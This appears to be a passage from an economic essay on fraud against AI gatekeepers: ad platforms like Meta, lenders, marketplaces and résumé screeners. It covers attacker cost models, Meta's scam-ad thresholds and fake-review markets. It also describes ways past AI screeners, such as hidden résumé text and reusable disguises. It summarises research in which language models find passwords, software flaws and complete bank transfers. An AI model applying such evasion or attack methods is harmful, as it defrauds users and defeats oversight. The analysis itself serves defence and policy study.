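Price seems to be part of the reason. The odds that criminals used an exploit on a large scale fell by half when its price doubled, and doubled when the number of replies to its advertisement doubled. The most popular products were exploit kits, which customers rented for an average of about $700 for three weeks, while exploits sold on their own averaged nearly $3,000. The kits were cheaper partly because their exploits were old. Half of them reached the market more than nine months after the flaw became public. Many buyers evidently preferred cheap, older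 exploits that still worked to new ones.

These are correlations from a single market with 38 products. Newer exploits also cost more and have had less time to spread, which could explain some of the effect of price. Still, the pattern is what Herley's argument predicts. But the argument offers limited comfort, because the few methods that criminals did adopt caused most of the harm, and a seller could supply the same method to many customers at once.

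### One gate, many attackers

Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on defenders differing from one another. Two billion people have different passwords, habits and banks, and an attacker has to find the ones for whom a method works. A company's AI gatekeeper, by contrast, usually judges similar submissions with the same model. A disguise that gets one counterfeit listing approved will probably work for the next one, so the attacker can stop searching. In Herley's terms, d, the share of targets that are viable, might be 50% instead of 1 in 10,000. If 1 attempt in 20 has to succeed for the attack to pay, T/d is 0.1. Because this is below one, the attacker doesn't need to sort good targets from bad.

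The protection that careless people get from everyone else's caution also disappears, because honest advertisers can do nothing to lower a scammer's chance of approval. Many attackers can probe the same model, and only one has to find a way through, since they can sell the method to the others. This is much closer to the weakest-link picture. Even so, blocking everything in advance may not be the company's best choice. Böhme and Moore, in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, describe a defender who can buy a separate defence against each of many threats, and suggest that letting some attacks succeed can be more rational than over-investing.

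A single gate has an advantage for the defender too. If criminals learn to exploit a common password habit, millions of people have to change it. A company can retrain one model and stop a trick everywhere, so the attacker has to recover the cost of developing the trick before that happens. If development costs D and the attacker can make n attempts before the company responds, the attack pays when

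n × [pG − c − (1 − p)F] > D.

Suppose a method costs $20,000 to develop and earns an average of $5 per attempt. It breaks even after 4,000 attempts. If the company blocks it after 1,000, the attacker loses $15,000 even though the average attempt was profitable. Allodi cites research in which attackers kept using some software exploits for up to two or three years before most of them switched to another. Tricks against a closely watched gatekeeper should stop working sooner. But the company has to notice them before it can block them, and a wrongly approved submission looks like any other approval until somebody complains.

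### How well each gate fits

Attackers who get past a gatekeeper still have to collect their money. This part of Herley's argument applies to some gatekeepers much better than others.

Lenders can rely on this view the least, because an approved loan pays out cash. The cost of each attempt is mainly what deters fraudsters. Every application needs an identity that will survive the lender's checks, so preparing a thousand applications costs far more than preparing one. Loan fraud is therefore largely non-scalable, but a loan can be large enough to cover the cost. Raff and colleagues' exception for banks is consistent with this.

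A scam advertiser first has to get past the same gatekeeper as every other advertiser. Once the ad is running, the scammer has to find the few viewers who will send money, and then keep payments that a bank may try to reverse. Herley's model describes this second stage well. However, the platform may make the search easier if it shows each ad to the people most likely to respond.

Counterfeiters don't have to look for victims, since shoppers come to the marketplace ready to buy. But they do have to obtain and ship goods, so their costs rise with their sales, unlike a spammer's. A marketplace that handles payments may also be able to withhold the money if it discovers the fraud in time. Herley's argument therefore applies to the counterfeiter's costs and payments, but not to the search for targets.

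Getting a résumé past an AI screener earns an applicant nothing directly. The applicant still has to get through interviews, where one sceptical interviewer can end the attempt, and then do the job well enough to keep it. This should discourage anyone who has to pay for each attempt. But a job seeker who is applying anyway can add a line of hidden text at almost no cost, and may see little to lose if the honest application would probably have failed. Herley's profit constraint doesn't apply when an attempt costs nothing, so huge numbers of applicants could try the trick even if hardly any got a job from it.

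## The view that cheap AI removes the limits on attackers

Herley's argument that most possible attacks are never profitable depends heavily on the cost of human effort. If an AI model can, for a few cents, research a target and write something that person will believe, attacks that were too expensive in 2011 could become profitable even if the victims and defences stay the same.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make this argument about computer crime in general in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They argue that attackers have had to choose between targeting many people and tailoring an attack to each one, and that an AI model that reads and writes without supervision could let them do both, by writing a different phishing email for each of millions of people.

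### Small targets and tailored attacks

Carlini and colleagues start from a simple equation:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack.

The cost of developing an attack explains why criminals mostly ignore obscure software. Suppose each affected user is worth $1 to an attacker, and finding a usable flaw costs $500,000 in a program with 10 million users and $20,000 in a program with 10,000 users. Attacking the popular program earns $9.5 million, while attacking the obscure one loses $10,000. If an AI model can find the flaw in the obscure program for $1,000, attacking it earns $9,000.

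AI could also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers make much the same demand of everyone, because reading each victim's files by hand would take too long. An AI model could read all the files and look for whatever each victim would pay most to keep private.

Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable model. Carlini and colleagues point out that if it gets 10% of attempts wrong, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. That holds when a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but an attacker who loses a $4 account with every rejection has to care about accuracy too.

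Tailored attacks are still non-scalable in Herley's sense, because each extra target takes more computing. But a lower cost per target changes who is worth attacking. If a successful attack brings in $1,000 and each attempt costs $100, the attacker profits only if more than 10% of targets fall for it. At $8 per attempt, that threshold falls to 0.8%.

The researchers didn't test AI gatekeepers. Their reasoning applies most easily to small ones, such as a regional lender's application system, which few criminals would have paid an expert to study.

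### What the experiments found and cost

Carlini and colleagues tried several of these attacks on public data, their own files and test accounts. The emails they used came from Enron, an energy company whose internal messages became public.

| Task given to an AI model | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in half a million emails | Over 600, compared with about 300 for an ordinary scanning tool | $60–100, compared with $1.50 |
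| Describe the relationships of 150 employees from their email | Revealed one extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |
| Find private financial documents among a million web images | 12 images | About $10,000 |
| Find security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | 19 real flaws, 3 of them serious | $270 |
| Send $500 through a bank's website | Completed the steps | $3 |

The password search was already close to profitable. The researchers estimated that the AI model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They judged the searches of relationships, images and browser extensions too expensive to run widely. The image search cost more than $800 per useful find. The extension search cost $90 per serious flaw, but the researchers also had to check 54 reports by hand, 35 of which were wrong. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of $501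 for flaws of this kind. A flaw in an extension with fewer than 1,000 users would presumably be worth much less.

Two of the tests also met obstacles that cheaper computing doesn't remove. The model could not confirm the extension flaws by itself, partly because that often required opening social media accounts. In the transfer test, AI did the clerical work for $3, but the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before they pay a new recipient, which would have blocked a real theft.

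### How much a price fall saves an attacker

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and prices have fallen a long way since. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

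The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. The slower rate may be more relevant to many frauds, since an old model can already write a plausible product description. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold per year.

By September 2026, 16 months after Carlini and colleagues' paper, the $270 extension search would have cost about $9 if prices had fallen 13-fold a year, or about $34 if they had fallen 4.7-fold a year. These estimates extrapolate from exams and games to a task that Epoch AI didn't measure. Even so, an attack that was too expensive in 2025 only because of computing costs may well be affordable now.

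Attacks on AI gatekeepers have other costs. Suppose an attempt costs $10, and AI reduces only the labour part, 13-fold. The saving depends on how much of the $10 was labour:

| Labour | Accounts, identities and other costs | New total | Fall in total cost | Total if labour were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | $1.00 | $1.69 | 83% | $1.00 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.38 | 46% | $5.00 |
| $2.00 | $8.00 | $8.15 | 18% | $8.00 |
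| $0.50 | $9.50 | $9.54 | 5% | $9.50 |

If a wrong approval earns $100 and there is no penalty, the attacker in the third row used to need a pass rate above 10% to profit and now needs one above 8.15%. A second 13-fold fall would save that attacker only 14 cents more per submission. An attacker who writes each submission by hand but pays little for accounts gains far more.

Better submissions could matter more than cheaper ones. If AI raised the third attacker's pass rate from 8% to 16%, an average loss of 15 cents per attempt would become an average gain of $7.85. A better ad could also raise the gain by persuading more of the people who see it.

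Cheap AI also reduces the one-off cost of developing a method. In the earlier example, the attacker spent $20,000 on a method that earned $5 per attempt, and lost $15,000 because the company blocked it after 1,000 attempts. If AI cuts the development cost 13-fold, to about $1,540, the attacker breaks even after 308 attempts and has made a profit of about $3,500 by the time the company blocks the method. To prevent that profit, the company would have to respond about three times faster.

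### Evidence that AI has made fraud pay better

The Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime, first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives overall totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses were AI-related.

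The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The type of fraud probably explains most of that gap. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. AI-related investment complaints averaged about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for all cryptocurrency investment fraud. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams never realise how far AI was involved, which would make the count of AI-related complaints too low, though other victims may wrongly blame AI.

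The FBI has no earlier count for comparison, but the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, does. *AI Ads Are Flooding Black Friday With Fake Gifts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that scam complaints to the bureau that mention AI rose from 1,855 in 2025 to 4,312 by late November 2026. Part of the increase could come from people becoming quicker to suspect AI.

In Tuoi Tre News' *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026), experts say AI lowers the cost of a convincing product demonstration. Video ads for heated robes, advent calendars and pet accessories drew millions of views before Black Friday, and some of the products didn't exist. One shopper paid more than $200 for four robes after repeatedly seeing ads on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the shop's website soon disappeared. In an October 2026 survey, 43% of Americans said AI-generated ads had duped them.

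None of this shows that AI helped the ads past a gatekeeper. A scammer with a real robe and a camera might have got similar ads through. The AI-made video mainly helps persuade shoppers once the ad is running, and people are now poor judges of such material. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2026 finding that US adults correctly identify AI images from recent models only 54% of the time, compared with about 71% for early Midjourney models. A human reviewer who judged an ad by its pictures might do no better. Google's system also considers the age and behaviour of the advertiser's account, which a better video doesn't change.

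The FBI categories most relevant to gatekeepers are small. The FBI received 609 complaints about AI-related non-payment or non-delivery, which would include fake shops, with losses of $3.7 million. Losses from AI-related identity theft were $1.6 million. These figures surely miss many small losses, since the average non-delivery complaint was for about $6,100 and few people report a $50 loss to the FBI. Some investment scams also start with an ad, but others start with a message or video call that doesn't pass through an advertising gatekeeper.

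Evidence on hacking is mixed too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says AI has made attacks faster and cheaper, but that attackers are still exploiting familiar weaknesses. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The two findings are compatible, because the British agency was describing attacks on organisations, mostly after the second poll, and attempts can increase without producing more victims.

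### Organisations that defend themselves late

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that cheap AI will do the most damage at "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and have few security staff. They cite government figures showing that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

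Neglect of this kind could be a sensible gamble while vulnerable companies outnumbered skilled criminals. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it a bad one by running attacks with less supervision, coaching people who lack technical training, and removing clues that help police identify a culprit. Removing those clues would lower the expected penalty, F, as well as the cost of an attempt.

They doubt that such organisations will respond in time, because even a company that knows about its weaknesses can leave them unfixed. Equifax, a US credit bureau, commissioned an audit that found eight deficiencies in how it installed security updates. It still hadn't fixed them years later, in 2017, when attackers used a flaw with an available update to steal the records of about 148 million Americans.

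Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of whether extra effort favours attackers or defenders. It found that when both sides invest little, investing more tends to help the attacker, who is likely to find flaws the defender has missed. At high levels of investment, it tends to help the defender, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws, but a company that never increases its effort doesn't reach those levels.

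Google and Amazon are not trailing-edge organisations. A small lender or employer might be, but many of them rent their gatekeeper. When Upstart updates its models, for example, every lender that uses them gets the new defence. A company is more likely to be vulnerable if it built its own system years ago and hasn't retrained it, or if it rents a good system and ignores its warnings.

### Getting paid has not become 13 times cheaper

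Critics of this view can accept that labour has become cheap and still expect most attacks to fail at the payment stage. An AI model that can write to a thousand victims at once still can't supply a thousand bank accounts that will survive scrutiny. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' Bitcoin address, according to Murphy and Stone. The attackers' motive remains unclear, however, so money may not have been the aim.

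Cryptocurrency weakens this reply. It was involved in $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment once it has gone through. Governments do recover some of the money. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced that the department had restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites. But $700 million is about a tenth of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. The need to collect payment limits attackers most when the victim pays by card, as most online shoppers do, or when a marketplace holds the money before passing it on.

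### Defenders buy the same AI

AI makes a gatekeeper's checks cheaper as well as an attacker's labour, and checks may be a larger share of the gatekeeper's costs than labour is of the attacker's. Suppose a company pays 1 cent to check each submission and 1% are dishonest, so it spends $1 on checks for every dishonest submission. A 13-fold fall in price cuts this by 92%, while the attacker who pays mostly for accounts saves 18%. The company could instead keep its budget and do 13 times as much checking, such as opening every link in an ad or comparing every figure in a loan application. But mistakenly turning away an honest customer still costs as much as before, and it will happen more often if AI makes dishonest submissions look more like honest ones.

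The company also sees everybody's submissions. Christina Inge, a digital media expert quoted by Tuoi Tre News, describes scammers testing "hundreds of ad variations" to find an audience. A shopper sees one or two of these, while the company can see them all and may notice that they share a payment card or lead to the same website. But it can't see straight away whether the robe exists, and the shop could be gone before buyers complain.

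Attackers have a harder time learning from failure. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a model made mistakes while controlling a web browser and corrected them using the error messages. A gatekeeper may return only a refusal, and an employer may not reply at all. The attacker then has to guess whether the text, the account or the payment details caused the problem.

Trial and error is slow when few attempts succeed. Suppose an attacker has two versions of a submission, one that passes 2% of the time and one that passes 4%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the attacker needs about 1,100 attempts with each. At $8.15 per attempt, the test costs about $18,000 before any earnings. With 4-cent accounts and free labour, it costs about $90. A company can therefore make AI less useful to attackers by making accounts more expensive. It can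 also withhold its reasons for refusing submissions, but then honest applicants can't correct their mistakes either.

Scammers get much better feedback from the public than from gatekeepers. They can see within hours which version of an ad produces sales. Cheap AI may therefore help them persuade victims sooner than it helps them evade gatekeepers, which fits the evidence on fake holiday gifts.

### Measuring who gains more

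The best single measure is the attacker's cost per wrong approval, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate (c/p). Suppose AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $10 to $8.15 while better checks halve the pass rate from 4% to 2%. Each wrong approval then costs about $408 instead of $250, so the gatekeeper has gained more than the attacker even though attempts are cheaper. A company could estimate this cost by giving testers a fixed budget every quarter, letting them use the latest AI models, and dividing the budget by the number of dishonest submissions they get approved. The testers would have to pay market prices for accounts and identities, or find out what attackers pay, because otherwise the test would measure only the part of the cost that AI reduces.

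Beside that figure, the company should publish its own costs and the share of honest submissions it rejects. Otherwise, it could halve the pass rate just by setting a stricter threshold. It should also record how many wrong approvals attackers get with each new method before the company blocks it, since AI lets attackers recover their development costs sooner.

Repeated surveys measure harm to the public better than complaint counts do. The polls that Edelman used asked people in June and again in September about their experience of cyber incidents. A similar poll could ask how much money people lost to fake shops and how much their bank or card company returned, without asking them to guess whether a scammer had used AI.

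## The view that the gatekeeper's own profits set the level of abuse

If a company protects its revenue by letting through submissions that its AI has marked as suspicious, the cost of fooling the gatekeeper matters less. A more accurate model would then help only if the company acted on its warnings.

The main evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which earned almost all of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes later honoured and republished.

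### What Meta's staff wrote

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. The staff estimates imply that advertisers paid about $1.28 per thousand showings. Storm's spammers earned about 0.8 cents per thousand emails, so scam advertisers must expect far more from each person they reach.

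Meta's automated systems had flagged many of these advertisers. But according to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if the systems estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more, and it charged higher prices to likely scammers below that threshold. A small advertiser could receive at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 and stayed open.

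Meta also limited how much revenue enforcement could cost. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake. At the 2024 rate, higher-risk scam ads would have brought in $3.5 billion over those six months, so the limit was about 4% of that amount. The limit may have allowed more enforcement than this suggests, because another advertiser can buy the space that a removed ad leaves. If the replacements paid 90% as much, Meta could remove $1.35 billion of ads and lose $135 million.

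Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is better evidence that policy affected the level of abuse. Chinese companies can advertise to people abroad, and Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from them came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta's AI is unlikely to have become so much easier to fool within a few months. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

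Some large Chinese agencies also had protection from automatic removal. If Meta's systems flagged one of their ads, it kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Horwitz tested this with ads offering a 10% weekly return. In an early test without an agency, Meta's systems shut down a flagged ad immediately. Through the agencies' accounts, the ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool also offered ten more enticing versions.

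In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

This evidence doesn't show how many scam ads fool the AI completely. Meta's estimates cover only ads that it could recognise as suspicious, at least in hindsight, so the share of all abuse that it knowingly tolerated is unknown.

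### Meta's reply

Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate behind the $16 billion figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true number was lower because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a new number. He said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on enforcement and then went ahead with that spending. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A November 2024 strategy document had said Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, which Stone denied.

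Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Meta (2026) later put the full-year total at over 159 million and said it had removed 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) argues that the company has its own reasons to fight fraud, because scams undermine trust in the advertising its business depends on.

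Meta gave a lower estimate of scam revenue in early 2026. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told a London conference that "real scams" might have accounted for 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026). She said the 10% figure also included suspicious ads that were not conclusively fraudulent, and ads from legitimate businesses that scammers seemed to have copied. The lower estimate comes to $5–7 billion, less than half of the $16 billion. That is still a large financial incentive, and it is close to the $7 billion that staff had attributed to higher-risk scam ads.

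David Agranovich, another Meta executive, called the 10% figure "misleading" because it included ads that didn't violate Meta's scam policies, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads amid accusations*. But an ad can comply with those policies and still be a scam. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke Meta's rules. The rest included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to represent big technology companies.

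Meta's removal figures, like Google's, leave out the ads that stayed up. Fewer user reports could mean fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't act. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

Meta's executives did plan to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Santa Clara County, California, objects in its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) that Meta could meet these targets just by growing the rest of its business. The objection has some merit, because Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, and 7.3% of $200 billion is $14.6 billion, only about 12% less than the $16.6 billion implied by the 2024 estimate.

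### The most profitable threshold

A platform that cares only about profit would not ban every probable fraudster. Closing an account loses the platform revenue R, and the account's owner is a fraudster with probability q. Keeping a fraudster eventually costs the platform L, which includes fines, refunds and the loss of users who leave. Banning an honest client costs R plus an extra loss W, such as lost future business.

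On average, keeping the account is worth R − qL, and banning it is worth −(1 − q)W. Banning is therefore more profitable when −(1 − q)W > R − qL, or

q > (R + W)/(L + W).

This is the earlier threshold rule with one change: the fraudster is also a paying customer, which reduces the platform's net loss from a wrong approval to L − R. The following figures are illustrations, not Meta's own calculation:

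| Case | R | W | L | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud costs the platform little | $1,000 | $900 | $1,100 | 95% |
| Fraud costs the platform more | $1,000 | $900 | $2,900 | 50% |
| Fraud costs less than it brings in | $1,000 | $900 | $900 | Never |
| No revenue at stake, but wrongful bans are costly | $0 | $1,900 | $100 | 95% |

The first two rows differ only in how much of the harm falls on the platform.

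The third row resembles a comparison in the November 2024 strategy document. Meta's staff wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". If settlements were the only cost, a profit-maximising company would never ban these advertisers. Meta does ban some, so it presumably counts other costs, such as lost trust among users and honest advertisers. Scams can be bad for business, as Meta argues, but that justifies enforcement only until the next ban would cost Meta more than it saves.

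### Protecting honest advertisers

The last row of the table supports a more charitable explanation. A company with no interest in scam revenue could also choose a 95% threshold if it thought wrongful bans did great damage. The threshold alone is therefore not enough to infer the company's motive.

A high threshold for bans protects honest businesses. If the system's probabilities are accurate, no more than 5 in 100 advertisers banned at the 95% threshold are honest. Lowering the threshold to 50% would also ban advertisers whose probability of fraud is between 50% and 95%. If the average probability in that group were 70%, 30 of every 100 additional bans would hit honest businesses, some of which might depend on Facebook for most of their customers. The Santa Clara *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta emphasised avoiding mistaken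 removals over safety. The county presents this as a fault, but honest advertisers might want Meta to avoid mistaken removals.

Caution explains the number of flags less well. If each ad from an honest advertiser had an independent 30% chance of a false flag, the chance that eight ads in a row would all be flagged is about 1 in 15,000. Real mistakes are less independent, because a lawful cryptocurrency firm might set off the same alarm every time. A large advertiser may also run so many ads that 500 flags are a small share of them. But after several flags, the company could have a person investigate the account, which would reduce both kinds of error.

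A platform could also hold a suspicious ad until someone has checked it, which would delay an honest advertiser but not ban them. Concern for honest advertisers justifies a high threshold for bans, but it doesn't necessarily justify running an ad while doubts remain. Identity checks are another option, though Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue.

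### Charging suspects more

Meta's main alternative to a ban was the "penalty bid", which made likely scammers below the ban threshold pay more to win auctions for ad space. Stone told Reuters the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue, which is evidence that the policy wasn't only a way to make money from scams. He didn't say how large either change was.

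A surcharge raises the attacker's cost per attempt, c, so it drives out the least profitable scams first. Suppose three scam campaigns would take $120, $160 and $400 from victims, and each needs $100 of advertising. A surcharge that raises the price to $150 stops the first and leaves the other two. Victims lose $560 instead of $680, but the platform still collects $300, and it can sell someone else the space that the first campaign would have used.

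Uren (2025) calls the surcharge a "two-sided incentive" in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, because the scammer's penalty is also Meta's profit. The threshold formula shows how this could matter. If suspects keep buying the same number of ads and pay an extra amount S, the platform should ban them only when

q > (R + S + W)/(L + W).

In the table's second case, a $500 surcharge raises the threshold from 50% to 63%. In the first case, any surcharge above $100 makes it unprofitable to ban even someone the platform knows is a fraudster. The platform could avoid this effect and still make scams more expensive by giving the surcharge to victims or to an anti-fraud charity.

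In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads run by Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Under the policy, Meta began charging the company more. Meta later cut ties with it, and a Reuters reporter who went to look for its registered headquarters found that the address didn't exist.

Honest businesses pay the surcharge when Meta wrongly suspects them. The Santa Clara complaint alleges that scammers' bids also raise prices for everyone else in the auction. It further alleges, "on information and belief", that Meta can adjust the 95% threshold to meet revenue targets. That phrase means the county's lawyers believe the claim but have not yet shown direct proof.

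### Lawsuits and fines since the Reuters reports

If this view is right, abuse should fall when the platform bears more of its cost. Several governments are trying to shift that cost by suing Meta. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued for civil penalties and the company's profits, according to the V.I. Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* (2025). Wagner (2026) reported Santa Clara County's suit in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring a scams case against Meta, as Stanciuc reported in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). The state cites the surcharges in its complaint and asks the court to make Meta give up its profits from the ads.

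In the first case, giving up the revenue would add $1,000 to L and lower the illustrative threshold from 95% to 63%, if courts caught every fraudster the platform kept.

US courts have so far dismissed several private suits. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a case over fraudsters' Facebook ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over schemes that cost investors nearly $30 million, because federal securities law barred the claims. Stanciuc's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta has also invoked Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what others post, against a suit over fake investment ads.

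Europe may prove more expensive for Meta. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Among other faults, it found that users lacked adequate tools for reporting high volumes of scam ads, which is another reason to doubt that fewer reports mean fewer scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

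If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, compared with the $1 billion in penalties that Meta's staff had anticipated. That would be less than two years of revenue from higher-risk scam ads at the 2024 rate, though those ads ran worldwide and the fine would concern only the European Union.

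### Who bears the loss at each gate

Most of the money lost to a scam ad belongs to someone other than the platform. Reuters reported that a British regulator found Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Meta's ads may not have caused all of those losses because, as Uren points out, some scammers may only have used WhatsApp to talk to victims they had found elsewhere.

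A lender that keeps its loans bears the losses from fraud, so it has a reason to screen applicants even without a regulator. Suppose it would earn $800 from an honest borrower on a $7,600 loan and lose the whole $7,600 to a fraudster. It should refuse any applicant with more than about a 9.5% chance of being a fraudster (800/8,400). A company that arranges loans for a fee and passes them to investors has a weaker incentive to screen, since it suffers mainly if the investors later demand better terms or stop buying.

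Marketplaces fall between lenders and advertising platforms. A marketplace that takes a 15% commission on a $40 counterfeit earns $6. If it refunds buyers who complain after the seller has disappeared, it loses money once more than 15% of buyers claim a refund. It therefore has a strong reason to stop goods that never arrive or soon break, but much less reason to stop a convincing fake that satisfies buyers. The brand owner bears much of the loss from such a fake, so brand owners' complaints and lawsuits matter more than refunds.

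Employers earn no revenue from dishonest applicants, so they lose none by rejecting them. A wrongly approved résumé may waste only a recruiter's time if an interviewer notices the problem, but an unsuitable hire can cost months of salary. Rejecting an honest applicant often does the employer little harm, because another qualified person has applied for the same job. An employer is therefore more likely to make the opposite mistake from Meta's and reject people on slight suspicion. The rejected applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer may never find out that it turned away an honest person.

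## Does cheating rise with the reward? Evidence from marketplace listings

If attackers respond to money, the sellers with the most to gain should cheat the most. Review sites and marketplaces are good places to check this because thousands of sellers face the same gatekeeper, but a higher rating is worth far more to some than to others. Sellers can raise their ratings by buying favourable reviews, which the site's software has to distinguish from honest ones.

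### Which businesses cheat on Yelp

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp. They couldn't observe fraud directly, so they counted the reviews that Yelp's filtering algorithm had marked as suspicious, about 16% of the total.

A restaurant was more likely to post fake reviews about itself when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. A fake review raises the average more when there are few others. One five-star review raises a three-star average by 0.4 stars if the restaurant has four reviews, but by only about 0.005 if it has 400. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants that faced more competition received more negative fake reviews, presumably from their rivals.

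But the filter is an imperfect measure of fraud. Suppose 10% of reviews are fake at both new and established restaurants, and the filter catches 80% of the fakes at new ones but only 40% at established ones. Researchers would count 8% and 4%, and conclude that new restaurants cheat twice as much. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, which didn't rely on the filter, and found support for their main results. This evidence still covers only the cheats who got caught.

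Research on hotels supports the same conclusion. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a 2014 study in which Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared hotel reviews on different travel sites. The patterns suggested that independent hotels whose owners had only one property promoted themselves more, and that their nearby competitors received more negative reviews.

### How sellers bought reviews on Amazon

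*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) directly observed how Amazon sellers buy reviews. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants sampled posts in private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products. In the usual deal, the reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a full refund from the seller through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a cash payment, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

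From late March to October 2020, the researchers found about 23 active groups a day. The average group had 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though many sellers and reviewers probably belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

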